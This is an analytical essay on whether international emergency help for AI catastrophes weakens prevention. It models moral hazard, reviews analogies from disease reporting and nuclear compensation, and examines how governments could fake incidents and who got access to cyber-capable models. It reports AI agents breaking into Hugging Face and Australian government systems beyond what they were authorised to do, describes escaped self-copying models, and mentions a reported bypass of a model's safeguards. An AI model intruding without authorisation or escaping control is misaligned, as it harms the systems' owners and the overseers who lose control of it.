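Heavy local losses do not make people indifferent to outside help in any of these fields. Their response depends more on what they expect to receive than on how severe the danger is. It is clearest where aid arrives every year, as in health, or where foreign intervention could bring political gains, as in Kosovo. The evidence is weaker where help is uncertain or comes only after a disaster. This matches the model, in which the share of the loss that outsiders cover matters but the size of the loss alone does not. Kosovo is therefore a poor guide to a modest AI treaty, unless the treaty would protect the gains from taking risks.

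Household insurance can have much larger effects, but it covers a different kind of loss. A policy typically repays most of the damage, under a contract the customer can enforce. Much of the evidence also concerns what people do after a loss. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s and 1980s, medical spending was about 45% higher for Americans with free care than for those who had to pay 95% of the bill up to a limit. They were using more care, which is different from taking more risks with their health. When disasters are rare, people often misjudge the danger even without cover. Raschky and Schwindt note that households buy too little disaster insurance partly because they underestimate the danger and partly because they expect relief.

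Lending to governments is a closer comparison in one respect, since the rescuers are governments and international bodies. Kuperman compares humanitarian intervention to IMF rescues, which may encourage banks to lend to risky countries even when a rescue is only probable. But those lenders earn interest in good years and lose only money in bad ones, and a rescue can repay nearly all of it. After Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95, a package of about $50 billion helped the government repay foreign holders of its short-term dollar-linked bonds in full. The Mexican economy still shrank by about 6% in 1995, so the rescue gave the bondholders much more reason to be careless than it gave Mexico.

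## Which kinds of help weaken prevention, and which reduce harm overall?

Money sent to the source state after an AI catastrophe repays part of that state's loss but doesn't reduce the damage abroad. Engineers who shut down an escaped model can reduce both. Either kind of help gives the source state a reason to spend less on prevention, but the engineers' help may still leave people in other countries safer than no help would.

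### Comparing the damage at home and abroad

Suppose that emergency help cuts the source state's own loss by a share a and outside harm by a share b. In the model of the safety budget, the prospect of this help multiplies the chance of an incident by 1/(1 − a). Each incident then does only 1 − b times as much damage abroad, so expected outside harm changes by the factor

(1 − b)/(1 − a).

Outsiders are safer if b is larger than a, and less safe if it is smaller.

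In the base case, without help, the yearly chance of an incident is 0.4% and expected outside harm is $2.0 billion a year. Money that covers 20% of the source state's loss raises the chance to 0.5% and expected outside harm to $2.5 billion. Containment that cuts the source state's loss by 20% raises the chance by the same amount, but it also cuts an incident's outside harm by 30%, so expected outside harm falls to $1.75 billion.

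The source state saves about $0.45 billion a year on prevention whether it expects money or help with containment. If it expects money, other states suffer an extra $0.5 billion a year in expected damage and pay another $0.5 billion a year in aid on average. If it expects help with containment, everyone gains, provided the helpers can keep their teams ready for less than $0.25 billion a year.

The table applies the formula to the five forms of help. The shares are assumptions, chosen to show how the forms might differ.

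| Form of help | Cut in own loss (a) | Cut in outside harm (b) | Expected outside harm ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Warnings and fixes | 5% | 15% | 1.79 |
| Expert teams | 10% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Containment | 20% | 30% | 1.75 |
| Replacement services | 10% | 2% | 2.18 |
| Money | 20% | 0% | 2.50 |

Warnings and fixes probably do more good abroad than in the country where an attack begins. A fix that keeps a model out of one country's hospital systems works in every other country, and copying it costs almost nothing. It may come too late for the first country but in time for those the attack reaches a few days later.

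The effect of expert teams depends on their task. Engineers who rebuild a ministry's network help only the source state, while those who trace copies of the model protect everyone the copies might attack. The European Union already promises its members similar help with cyberattacks through a €36 million scheme, described in ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), that pays private security companies to respond to major incidents. That sum is less than 0.01% of the base-case loss, so even if the teams prevented a hundred times as much damage as they cost, they would prevent less than 1% of the loss.

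The EU has extended the scheme to Moldova, the first country outside the Union to receive help (Agence Europe, *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*), and since then to Ukraine (Digital Watch, *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*). ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reserve, does not disclose who has used it or for what, so outsiders cannot check whether members have become less careful.

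The scheme is partly self-interested. The law behind it, as published by the Council of the EU, cites a "clear risk of rapid spillover of incidents" between member states and from countries outside the Union. Because other states want to avoid spillover, containment is the most dependable form of help. The state where an incident starts could probably count on much of it without a treaty, so promising it formally should weaken prevention very little.

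Containment can still leave outsiders worse off if nearly all the damage occurs in the source state. For example, if the model mainly attacked that country's power grid, a foreign team might reduce the loss there by 20% but reduce outside harm by only 5%. Expected outside harm would then rise to about $2.4 billion a year.

Replacement services are usually like financial aid in that they mostly help the recipient. For example, a substitute AI system for a hospital mostly benefits that hospital's patients. But a government might hesitate to shut down a compromised model that its hospitals depend on. If a substitute let the government shut the model down a day earlier, people abroad could benefit more than the patients.

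For outsiders, money is the least attractive kind of help. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) studies how people harmed by AI in another country could get compensation, a problem Tran thinks researchers have neglected. Tran warns that state-backed compensation could let companies keep the profits from AI while the public pays for the losses, and could encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. Tran is also less sure than some advocates of public compensation that AI deserves the same support as vaccines, because private companies develop most of it for profit. This objection applies much more to paying for damage than to helping stop it.

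### Response capacity is scarce

The kinds of help that best protect outsiders need people and procedures in place beforehand. Even researchers who study AI emergencies can focus on prevention rather than this preparation. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes, and say they are more interested in the building codes.

Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risks, but argues that governments may now achieve more by spending an extra dollar on response. Companies' safety policies contain few plans for a crisis that crosses categories, such as a cyberattack that disables the safeguards in a biological laboratory. If response is this neglected, the first few response teams could prevent a great deal of harm, and refusing to build them for fear of moral hazard would be a serious mistake.

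### Help in exchange for an early report

A promise of money can also protect outsiders if it leads the source state to report an incident sooner. Suppose the promise covers a fraction a of the state's own loss, and the earlier notice cuts outside harm by a fraction r. Expected outside harm is then multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − a), so outsiders gain when r exceeds a. For the $10 billion promise in the base case, early notice would have to reduce outside harm by more than 2%. Two extra days to block a self-copying model could plausibly reduce it by much more.

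The condition is harder to meet if most governments would report promptly anyway. If the promise changes a government's decision in only one incident in ten, early notice must cut the outside harm from that incident by more than 20% to offset a 2% covered share.

African governments' reports of meningitis provide the best evidence that help can encourage disclosure. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required visitors to be vaccinated, and governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would bring extra scrutiny of their citizens. From 1996, an international group offered subsidised vaccines to countries that reported enough cases to show they had an epidemic. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change.

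Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once vaccines depended on reporting, the share rose by about six points a year relative to that same trend. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar changes. The fall in meningitis reports was largest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries with a history of large epidemics. Governments outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

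Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that they cannot prove the policies caused these changes. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, and that method could also have increased reporting. But it should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, and reporting rose more outside it. The vaccines were a form of containment, so the evidence is stronger for that kind of help than for cash.

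Rewarding countries for reporting carries its own risk. One Health Trust (2011) warns that countries may cut back their own surveillance if subsidies depend on it. Similarly, a government that expected help with AI incidents might leave other countries to detect them. A treaty should therefore require members to monitor their own companies.

### What South Africa lost by reporting Omicron

On 25 November 2021, South Africa announced that its scientists had detected a new COVID-19 variant, later called Omicron. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* reports that the early information helped WHO and other countries prepare for the coming wave. Many of those countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. The EU acted the next day, and by 13 December some 90 countries had imposed restrictions on South Africa.

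More than 600 South African tourism businesses surveyed in the first few days of the travel bans reported over $63 million in cancelled bookings, according to Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*. Passenger numbers on international and regional flights fell by 25% between November and December, usually a busy holiday season. In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in detecting variants.

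The other governments may have been acting rationally. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* found that travel restrictions can benefit public health in the countries that impose them. It also warned that such restrictions may make governments reluctant to share discoveries, which would shorten the time available to stop the next pandemic.

South Africa reported the variant even though it could expect restrictions and nobody had promised to compensate it. According to the African Union, scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong found the variant at about the same time, so silence would probably have delayed discovery by only a few days. If an AI company lost control of a model, its government might have a better chance of hiding the incident, at least until the model did visible damage.

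After a report of an AI incident, other countries might block the source state's cloud services or ban its companies' models. Such a quarantine makes a negative in the formula because it adds to the source state's loss. If it added 10% to that loss and cut outside harm by 30%, expected outside harm would fall to $1.27 billion a year, which is less than with containment help. But a government that expects to be cut off has a reason to conceal the incident, and a quarantine that starts late may contain very little.

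Other states could compensate the source state for the quarantine without paying for the original damage. If a quarantine cost the source state $10 billion and the others repaid exactly that, it would still bear the whole $500 billion loss from the incident. It would have as much reason to prevent an incident as in the base case, and less reason to hide one.

### Making help depend on precautions

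Livestock farmers similarly decide how carefully to keep disease out and, if animals fall ill, whether to tell the authorities. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) studies how to design compensation when the government can observe neither the precautions nor the infection. According to teaching slides from Michigan State University, the alternative to reporting is to "shoot, shovel and shut up", and one payment cannot encourage both reporting and precautions without a second policy alongside it.

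The United States has tried to tie compensation for bird flu losses to prevention. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) pays farmers for poultry that it orders them to destroy. During the 2014–15 outbreak, it paid whether or not a farm had a plan to keep the virus out. In 2016 it began to require larger farms to state that they had such a plan and were following it, and in 2018 it added an audit of their paperwork every two years.

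The paperwork did not reliably show what happened on farms. By late 2024, 67 commercial sites had caught bird flu at least twice in the outbreak that began in 2022. They had received over $365 million of the nearly $1.1 billion paid in compensation, according to APHIS (2024). The agency's new rule, *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), gives a lower figure for repeat infections, about $227 million. It says that farmers might neglect precautions if they expect compensation regardless, and it requires previously infected commercial farms to pass an inspection before restocking if they want the new birds to be eligible for compensation. Some of the 67 may have been unlucky, since even a careful farm near wild waterfowl can catch the virus again.

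If inspectors can observe precautions, conditional help can lead to stronger prevention than no help. Suppose other states offer to cover half the loss in the base case, but only if the source state spends $7.82 billion a year on prevention, the amount that would be best for everyone together. The source state would accept, because accepting would cost it $8.32 billion a year, including its remaining expected loss, while refusing would cost it $8.44 billion. Expected outside harm would fall from $2.0 billion to $1.0 billion a year, and the helpers would pay an average of $0.5 billion a year.

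Even the $10 billion promise could improve safety on these terms. A government loses little by spending slightly more than the amount that is best for it, so it would raise spending from $6.44 billion to about $6.8 billion in return for the promise. Expected outside harm would fall to about $1.7 billion a year. The calculation assumes that every extra dollar actually improves safety, which an inspector would find much harder to verify in an AI laboratory than on a poultry farm.

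The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, creates an international pool of public money for the victims of a nuclear accident. According to the IAEA, a state can join only if its laws hold nuclear operators liable without proof of fault and make them insure against claims. These conditions concern liability rather than reactor safety, but they increase what a careless operator stands to lose.

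### Leaving part of the bill with the source state

Another remedy is to make the source state bear the first part of every loss, like the excess on a car insurance policy. Under the nuclear convention, the state where the accident began must ensure that about $400 million is available before the international pool pays anything. The European *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy* sets higher limits. The operator's insurance or other guaranteed funds cover the first €700 million, the source state pays the rest up to €1.2 billion, and all members share only the cost between €1.2 billion and €1.5 billion. Tran suggests similar layers as a possible model for AI, with private insurers paying first and other states last.

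A first-loss rule works best for smaller incidents. If the source state had to bear the first $50 billion itself, it would receive none of the promised $10 billion after a $50 billion incident, but all of it after a $500 billion catastrophe. The rule does little if help has no upper limit. If other states paid for everything above the first $100 billion of the base-case loss, they would cover 80% of it, and expected outside harm would rise to $10 billion a year. The European agreement avoids this problem by capping the shared layer at €300 million.

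Treaties can also reserve money for victims outside the source state, as the worldwide nuclear convention does with half of its pool. If a $100 billion AI fund did the same, the source state could receive at most $50 billion, and the covered share would fall from 20% to 10% or less. Expected outside harm would be no more than about $2.2 billion a year, instead of $2.5 billion. The reserved half would not weaken prevention, because it would not repay any of the source state's own loss.

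Contributions to a fund could depend on how much risk each country creates. More than 90% of the nuclear compensation pool comes from states with nuclear power, according to the IAEA. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* sets the charge at 300 special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, for each unit of reactor capacity. This charge does not reward care, and neither does the American nuclear fee based on power output. A charge based on the computing power that countries use to train AI would have the same problem.

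Charging careful countries less would require estimates of each country's risk, and every government would want its own estimate to be low. A survey method that Trout proposes for AI developers, the Bayesian Truth Serum, could help. It pays experts more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which gives them a reason to be honest if they expect most others to be. Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. An international fund could likewise exclude a country's experts when setting that country's contribution. Nobody has tried this with governments, and a government could still press friendly countries to give favourable estimates.

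### Would helpers refuse in an emergency?

Conditions on help may fail just when they matter. If people are dying and an escaped model is spreading, other governments are unlikely to wait for an audit before sending engineers, partly because delay would put their own citizens at risk. The source state can foresee this and ignore the conditions.

Helpers could promise containment without conditions, because it can leave outsiders safer despite the moral hazard, and attach conditions to financial aid. Most of that money is needed weeks or months later, after the immediate danger has passed, and withholding it does not expose the helpers to the model. Food and medicine for victims would have to remain unconditional, but they would usually cover only a small share of the loss.

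A threat to withhold money can work even if it is uncertain. Suppose other states offer to cover half the loss in the base case if the source state keeps spending $6.44 billion a year, the amount it would spend without help. If the source state expects them to pay regardless, it will cut its budget. But if it sees just over a one-in-five chance that they would refuse to pay after a cut, it does better to keep spending. Even a 50% chance of refusal would not be enough to enforce the higher requirement of $7.82 billion.

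Governments can also decide who qualifies for help before an incident occurs. Under the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), a country outside the EU can use the Cybersecurity Reserve only if its agreement with the Union provides for it. The Act also stops further funding for threat-detection equipment if a member state has not joined a shared monitoring centre within two years. That penalty does not affect emergency help, and it is easier to enforce because officials can apply it when there is no crisis.

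Mengesha suggests another way to commit in advance. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in particular emergencies, and some could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. States could do the same through an international body. Keeping a careless state's bond after an inquiry would be much easier than refusing to rescue its citizens, although the countries with the most advanced AI might decline to post one.

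## How could governments manipulate a promise of emergency help?

Bonds and inspections can make a government take more care before an incident, but they do not stop it from misusing a promise of help afterwards. A state that spends heavily on prevention could still exaggerate an incident to get computers or money from abroad, and a state that sends engineers to help could have them spy on their hosts. Both are easier with AI than with floods or earthquakes, because outsiders struggle to check what caused an AI incident or how bad it is. The greatest harm may be that governments later stop trusting genuine calls for help.

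### What a requester could gain

Suppose a faulty software update shuts down a country's tax offices for a week. If the tax ministry uses AI agents, the government could falsely claim that one had escaped control and ask other states for expert teams, replacement computing and cash. The aid might be worth far more than the repair would cost. A government that can't buy the most advanced chips or models could also request them as emergency replacements and keep them after the crisis.

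Let G be the value of the help that a false claim brings in, P the cost of exposure, such as losing help in future, and d the chance of exposure. If an exposed government has to give the help back, exaggeration pays when

(1 − d)G > dP.

If help is worth $1 billion and the penalty for exaggerating is $4 billion, a government can expect to gain from exaggerating as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. Satellite images would almost certainly expose an exaggerated claim about a flood, but much of the evidence about an AI incident is in the logs of one company or ministry, and the government asking for help may control access to them.

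A leader can also choose when to declare an emergency. Declaring one shortly before an election could provide an excuse for censorship or a postponed vote, and the arrival of foreign engineers would make the emergency seem more real.

A government whose own company caused an incident could gain even more by blaming a foreign model. It might escape claims for compensation and receive sympathy as a victim. Attackers can rent servers in other countries and run models that someone else built, so the accused state might need weeks to prove its innocence.

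### What a helper could gain

Engineers sent to help another country trace an escaped model need to see the networks it entered and perhaps its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They could copy the weights for their own country's companies or leave themselves a way back into the networks. Intelligence agencies have used humanitarian work as cover. While searching for Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA arranged a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Distrust of real vaccinators grew after the story came out, and in 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in its operations.

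Helpers can also attach unrelated demands, as Western governments did when they tied money for Ukraine's nuclear plants to a treaty on nuclear weapons. After an AI incident, a helper might demand a trade concession or a contract for its own AI companies. The state hosting an escaped model's servers has the strongest bargaining position, because only that state has the authority to shut them down.

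Without waiting for a request for help, a government could announce that a rival's model had escaped and urge other countries to block the rival's cloud services. Even if the accusation later proved false, customers might have moved to the accuser's companies by then.

Real incidents can serve political purposes too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal tests. Although these were closed models, the incident became part of an argument within days over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that safety advocates feared similar attacks once open models caught up, which many people expected within three to six months. Many technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and dozens formed an alliance to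 build open-source defences. A government that wanted to ban a rival country's models could likewise cite an incident that those models had not caused.

### Did OpenAI underplay or overstate the July 2026 incident?

Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was one of its own, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's own employees had been unaware of the attack for several days. During the five days before OpenAI's disclosure, a victim government in Hugging Face's position could have blamed whichever country it liked. Even after the disclosure, outsiders had little way of telling whether OpenAI had underplayed or overstated what happened, a question Combs was asking two days later.

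For a while, the evidence on severity supported the view that the incident was overstated. On 30 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the models had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

Other breaches came to light in September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the agents did not reach anyone's medical records, but the government learned of the breach only after almost three months. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

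By then, OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, cites this as evidence that the company disclosed its problems slowly and only in part. On 2 October, the company disclosed a breach at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

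The Australian breaches were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so the researchers who played down that attack in July may have been right about it. But anyone deciding in July whether OpenAI's runaway models warranted an international response would have had only a small part of the story, most of it from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that a government manipulated these events, but they show how long a false account from a government could have lasted.

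### Which criteria could a government game?

A written test would give governments less freedom to call anything an emergency. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. An assessor applies the test's eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes: "escalate" if the incident requires international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or lending some capacity is enough, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

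Gomez and colleagues examined whether such criteria would miss real emergencies, but not whether a government could fake one, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each criterion works.

| Criterion | What the assessor checks | How a government could game it |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Whether AI helped cause the incident | Blame AI for an ordinary failure |
| Scope | Whether an exclusion applies, such as military use | Call a civilian system military to keep outsiders away |
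| Immediate escalation | Whether a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights have leaked, or its developer has lost control | Claim any of these without showing harm |
| Pattern | Whether recent incidents share a root cause | Group unrelated failures together |
| Harm | Whether recognised harm has reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale | Inflate the damage |
| Cross-border spread | Whether containment requires international coordination | Claim that copies are running abroad |
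| Irreversible cross-border harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | Describe repairable damage as permanent |
| Near miss | Whether a narrow escape exposed a weakness that others share | Present a routine test failure as a narrow escape |

An incident reaches "escalate" if it meets a condition for immediate escalation, or if it has done severe harm and spread across borders. The immediate conditions are the easiest to fake because they require no confirmed harm, but they are also the most useful for containment. Gomez and Machado defend them in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the danger to the damage. The conditions are modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. A foreign laboratory can test a smallpox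 sample, but a claim that a developer has lost control of a model may rest entirely on the developer's records.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five reached "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. Two reached "alert", and the researchers discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Another of the "escalate" cases was a wave of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, made with the chatbot Grok, that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Each image alone might have rated only 2 or 3 for severity, and the case reached "escalate" only because the researchers counted the images together.

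Ignoring patterns would mean missing harm that appears only across several failures, but a government that could choose which failures to combine might present unrelated complaints as an emergency. The framework limits this by requiring that the failures share a root cause and occur within a set period. An assessor would still need data from several companies to confirm the shared cause.

Cross-border spread is probably the hardest criterion to fake, since other countries can search their own networks for the model. Helpers could therefore send warnings and a small team on the requester's word, and wait for a second country to confirm the spread before committing more. This would not work for every danger. Gomez and Machado note that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any AI developer's systems and were detected only by national intelligence agencies and journalists. In such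 cases, confirmation would depend on intelligence agencies whose governments might have their own reasons for blaming someone.

### Do governments shade their figures to get aid?

Development aid provides a way to test whether governments misreport their own figures when help depends on them. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, and eligibility depends partly on whether national income per person is below a threshold. A government just above the threshold could gain by reporting a slightly lower income.

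Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of underreporting in the spread of reported incomes around the threshold. They used both the World Bank's current downloadable data, which statisticians have revised many times, and figures from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, which are closer to what governments first reported. They found a pattern consistent with underreporting in the old figures, but only among countries that depended on aid. The pattern held up under different statistical models but was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. It did not appear in the revised figures.

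*Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations*, a World Bank study, found no sign that incomes bunched just below the line, even though governments had a strong motive to stay under it because countries that crossed it also received significantly less aid from other donors. This result is compatible with that of Kerner and colleagues if the World Bank study used revised figures, since they found no bunching in those either.

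The evidence for misreporting is therefore modest, but it is worrying for emergency help because revisions seem to have corrected the income figures only eventually, whereas helpers after an AI incident would have to act on a government's first report. Economists also have agreed methods for measuring national income, but no comparable method exists for AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity scales cannot properly score harms such as psychological distress.

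### A fund with fixed triggers

Helpers could avoid relying on a government's word by agreeing in advance on measurable conditions that release money automatically. The World Bank tried this in 2017 with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Meenan explains in *The future of pandemic financing* that private investors put up $320 million for three years. If an outbreak met seven conditions at once, some of the money would go to poor countries and organisations responding to the outbreak. Otherwise the investors would get their money back with interest and a premium.

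One class of the bonds paid out only if an outbreak lasted at least 12 weeks and killed more than 2,500 people, including more than 20 in a second country, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. An independent company, AIR Worldwide, decided whether an outbreak qualified, so a leader could not obtain the money by declaring an emergency, and a donor could not withhold it to win a concession. The case counts originally came from governments, but a government could not have met the requirement for deaths in a second country by inflating its own count.

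These safeguards made the fund slow. COVID-19 met the 12-week condition on 23 March 2020, Artemis reports, but the outbreak still had to pass a test of how fast new cases were growing. It passed on 17 April, and ten days later, 17 weeks after the count had begun, the fund divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, according to the World Bank (2020). Meenan points out that 59 of the poorest countries had reported cases by the time the trigger was met, so a simpler measure would have revealed the crisis much earlier.

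Strict conditions can also exclude real emergencies. *The devil's in the detail* recounts that the bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2019 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the criteria. Meenan suspects that cost was one reason for the growth test, since each added condition lowers the premium by making a payout less likely.

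The facility also had a smaller pot of donors' money, which a committee could spend at its discretion. The committee approved funds for Ebola in the Congo in May 2018. It could act quickly because it did not have to wait for a formula, but this discretion left more room for lobbying.

### Could fixed triggers work for AI?

Waiting 12 weeks would be useless against a model that can copy itself in minutes, but shorter triggers are possible. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the criteria for a serious computer failure at a financial company include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or reaches at least two member states. A treaty could set similar thresholds for hospitals and banks. Outsiders could check some of them from abroad by testing whether a bank's services still responded.

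Such measures show that a system has failed, but not that AI caused the failure. Governments could agree to pay whatever the cause, which would remove any reason to blame AI for an ordinary breakdown. But the fund would then also have to cover failures caused by human hackers and faulty updates, and might weaken the incentive to prevent those too.

Any fixed threshold for payment also gives governments close to it a reason to delay recovery. If a large payment depended on an outage lasting 24 hours, a ministry that could restore service after 23 might wait. Payments that rose gradually with the damage would reduce this problem, though a government would still receive less money if it ended the outage sooner.

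Fixed triggers therefore work better for compensation, which can wait for measurements, than for containment, which has to start before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. Governments that send engineers will have to rely on judgement, at least for the first few days, and accept that some calls for help will be false.

### What would distrust cost?

In the base case, the prospect of containment help reduces expected outside harm from $2.0 billion to $1.75 billion a year, even though the source state spends less on prevention. That calculation assumes help always comes. Suppose instead that false alarms have made other governments so suspicious that they ignore a third of the state's genuine calls. Suppose also that the state does not foresee this, so it still accepts a 0.5% yearly chance of an incident.

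An incident does $350 billion of damage abroad if help comes and $500 billion if it does not, for a weighted average of $400 billion. Expected outside harm is then 0.5% of $400 billion, or $2.0 billion a year, which eliminates the promise's entire gain of $0.25 billion a year. That loss is about six times what a $10 billion promise adds to outside harm through moral hazard.

More generally, if helpers answer a fraction t of genuine calls and the source state expects them to answer all of them, the promise makes outsiders safer only when

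t > a/b,

where a is the cut in the source state's own loss and b the cut in outside harm. For the containment help in the base case, a is 20% and b is 30%, so helpers must answer more than two-thirds of the calls.

A state that foresaw the refusals would rely less on help and spend more on prevention. The chance of an incident would be 0.46% and expected outside harm about $1.85 billion a year, so roughly three-fifths of the gain would remain. The same figure applies if helpers answer every call but the source state turns a third of them away for fear of spying, provided it allows for its own reluctance when setting its safety budget.

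Helpers would often do better to answer a doubtful call. Containing a genuine catastrophe saves other countries $150 billion, so a country that would suffer 5% of their combined harm saves $7.5 billion. If its team costs $100 million to send, sending it is worthwhile if the chance that the call is genuine exceeds 1.3%. A state that made one false call every ten years would still be worth answering, since about one call in 21 would be genuine. With a false call every year, only about one in 200 would be genuine, and the country would do better to keep its team at home.

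## Would emergency help go to the states that need it most?

Helpers decide which calls for help to believe and which to answer first. If they send their best engineers to friendly states when other states are in greater danger, emergency help will prevent much less harm than it could. The closest real case is access to Claude Mythos, a family of AI models that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A bank or hospital can use such a model to repair its systems before an attacker gets in, so many governments wanted access in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that develops Mythos, and the US government both restricted access, at different times and for partly different reasons.

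### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American, that would use it for defence. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Until shortly before June, the only known user outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

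The company's reason was security. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker could use it as easily as a defender. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement. Each organisation Anthropic admitted increased the risk that access would leak.

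On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. All but India and Switzerland are American allies, and none is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also due to receive access.

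This pattern does not prove favouritism. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose failure could be catastrophic, and it estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Such organisations are concentrated in rich countries. When one of them repairs widely used software, users everywhere benefit, even in countries without access. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and it had admitted about 200.

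Influence may also have mattered. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and EU officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. A small, poor country's health ministry would find it much harder to get a meeting.

### What the US government decided

The White House had opposed an earlier expansion, telling Anthropic in late April that it objected to admitting about 70 more organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials feared the company lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the US government.

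The Commerce Department imposed a much stricter measure on 12 June, just after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5 that month, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

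On 26 June the department exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, the department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

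The government also had security reasons for its order, which cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models' capabilities. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that this fear has a factual basis but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on those grounds.

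The immediate cause of the order was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the order cut off allies without doing much to hinder attackers. Outsiders could not easily judge this because the government's letter to the company gave no details of its concern.

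### What the allies complained about

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were frustrated that the United States decided who could use the most capable models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The dispute was unsettled as NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7–8 July, but the official programme hardly mentioned the subject. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that AI was changing the threat and that NATO had to adapt.

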